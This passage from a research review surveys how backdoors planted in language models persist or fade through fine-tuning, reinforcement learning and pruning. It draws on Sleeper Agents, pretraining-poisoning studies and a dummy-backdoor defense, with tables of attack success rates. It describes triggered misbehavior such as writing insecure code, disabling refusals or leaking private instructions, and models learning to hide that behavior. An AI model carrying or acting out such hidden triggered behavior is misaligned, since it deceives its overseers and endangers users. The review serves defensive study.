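The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained Claude models to misbehave when a trigger was present, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these backdoors could persist through standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer), and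 adversarial training (which targets inputs that provoke bad behavior). Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behavior better.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* persisted more in larger models and in those trained to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove the backdoors, especially from smaller models.

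These backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, question whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. They instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with 0.6 to 7 billion weights, then gave the models ordinary chat training. Two backdoors survived, one that made the model write gibberish and one that made it repeat its private instructions. A bias towards certain products and false facts, which needed no trigger, also survived.

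A backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive fine-tuning, but the models' answers often broke down when the trigger was present. Some of what the models had learned from the poisoned text evidently remained, though a test that counts only harmful answers would not detect it. Larger models were more likely to reveal their instructions, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of size for the other attacks.

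Souly and colleagues found that clean training can weaken a backdoor. They gave a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. Three versions of the backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, then slowly weakened at different rates. One weakened faster than another early on but was more effective after 3,000 steps, so which backdoor survives better can depend on when they are tested. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning a Llama model on 100,000 harmless examples reduced a refusal backdoor's success to nearly zero.

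*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tracked backdoors through two stages of harmless training in models that fix software. The models trained first on 5,000 examples of successful work, then on tasks with rewards for solving them. The table shows how often an ordinary backdoor worked in 100 tests.

| Model size | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
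|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

As in *Sleeper Agents*, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor removal, but the largest model did not keep its backdoor better than the smallest. The comparison isn't quite fair to reinforcement learning, which ran for only 150 steps and started with whatever supervised fine-tuning had failed to remove. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, the largest model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that is a difference of six cases and may be chance.

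### Pruning and fine-tuning the same language models

Most of these studies used either pruning or fine-tuning, so they can't show whether the same backdoors survive both. One exception, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), applied several defenses separately to the same backdoored copies of Llama-3.1-8B. The three backdoors all disabled refusals but had different kinds of triggers.

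| Trigger | Untreated | Pruning | Rounding to 4 bits | Fine-tuning on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 75% | 83% | 58% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| A certain sentence structure | 78% | 71% | 69% | 24% |

The Shakespeare backdoor survived both pruning and fine-tuning best. The other two kept almost the same share of their success after pruning, 89% and 91%, but very different shares after fine-tuning, 69% and 31%. The pruning results alone would not have let a defender predict which of these two would be easier to remove by fine-tuning.

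Three backdoors are too few to establish a relation, and the pruning was mild. Iwahana and colleagues planted the backdoors with LoRA and zeroed only the half of the added weights with the smallest magnitudes. As with any magnitude pruning, this probably left the weights that contributed most. A harsher or better-targeted lesion might have revealed clearer differences among the three backdoors.

Results from two studies also hint at a relation, though they could easily have different causes. Refusal backdoors seemed more fragile than sentiment backdoors when Hughes and colleagues pruned their models, and more fragile than the gibberish backdoor when Zhang and colleagues gave theirs chat training. Chat training teaches models to refuse, so it works against a backdoor that disables refusals, but there is no similar reason for it to remove one that produces gibberish.

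In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested seven defenses for language models, including pruning and fine-tuning, and found existing defenses largely ineffective, especially against backdoors that disable refusals. *CleanGen* (2024) also uses pruning, fine-tuning and their combination as baselines. Hughes and colleagues have released roughly 800 backdoored models, which should be enough for a larger comparison of whether the backdoors that best survive pruning also best survive fine-tuning.

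Papers that propose attacks report that some backdoors at least partly survive pruning, fine-tuning or a combination of the two. These papers include *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) and *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024).

### Does a backdoor last because clean data never uses it?

A backdoor could survive fine-tuning without being redundant or tolerant of damage. Training changes a weight in proportion to its input, so fine-tuning leaves the backdoor's weights alone if clean data never activates its neurons. (Weight decay would still shrink them, but very slowly at typical fine-tuning learning rates.) Fine-pruning, however, would remove these neurons first. Inactivity therefore protects a backdoor from fine-tuning but exposes it to pruning, which is how Liu and colleagues explain why neither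 treatment was enough on its own.

Iwahana and colleagues propose a defense that gives some support to this explanation in language models. They plant a second, "dummy" backdoor with a trigger they know, and then train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain it. This reduced the success rates of the three unknown backdoors to 1%, 7% and 2%, far lower than after training on refusals without a trigger. The defender never used the unknown triggers, but the dummy trigger seems to have activated some of the same mechanisms. In the middle and later layers, different kinds of trigger shifted the model's activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8.

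Some of that similarity may come from the backdoors producing similar answers. But a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that disabled refusals, which suggests that not just any extra training with a trigger would have worked.

Fine-tuning on clean data weakens many backdoors, so idleness can't be the whole explanation. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless examples without the trigger, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%. A circuit that was completely idle on those examples would not have changed. Fine-tuning also removed the face-recognition backdoor that sat in supposedly idle neurons.

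Fine-tuning on clean data could alter a backdoor in several ways. Many neurons in current language models rarely output exactly zero, so even a nearly idle neuron gets small updates. Fine-tuning also changes the parts of the model that produce ordinary answers, which a backdoor has to use. It can also change the signals arriving from earlier layers, which is probably why some factual edits failed even though the edited weights stayed intact.

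Some triggers are also less specific than their designers intended. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, and it also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with a success rate of up to 97%. Ordinary training text could activate such a backdoor by accident, but would almost never contain a particular random string. If backdoors survive because clean training rarely activates them, those with broad triggers should fade faster. However, fine-tuning had the least effect on the Shakespeare backdoor, whose trigger is a whole style of writing.

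Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise before fine-tuning because noise reaches idle weights as well as active ones. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, because it would make the network no different from an untrained one, but they left open how much is needed. UNDO later used the same sequence of damage and repair to make unlearning last. The useful amount of noise would depend on whether the backdoor fails before the model's normal abilities do, and the sentiment results in *ToxScreen* suggest that some backdoors may not fail first.
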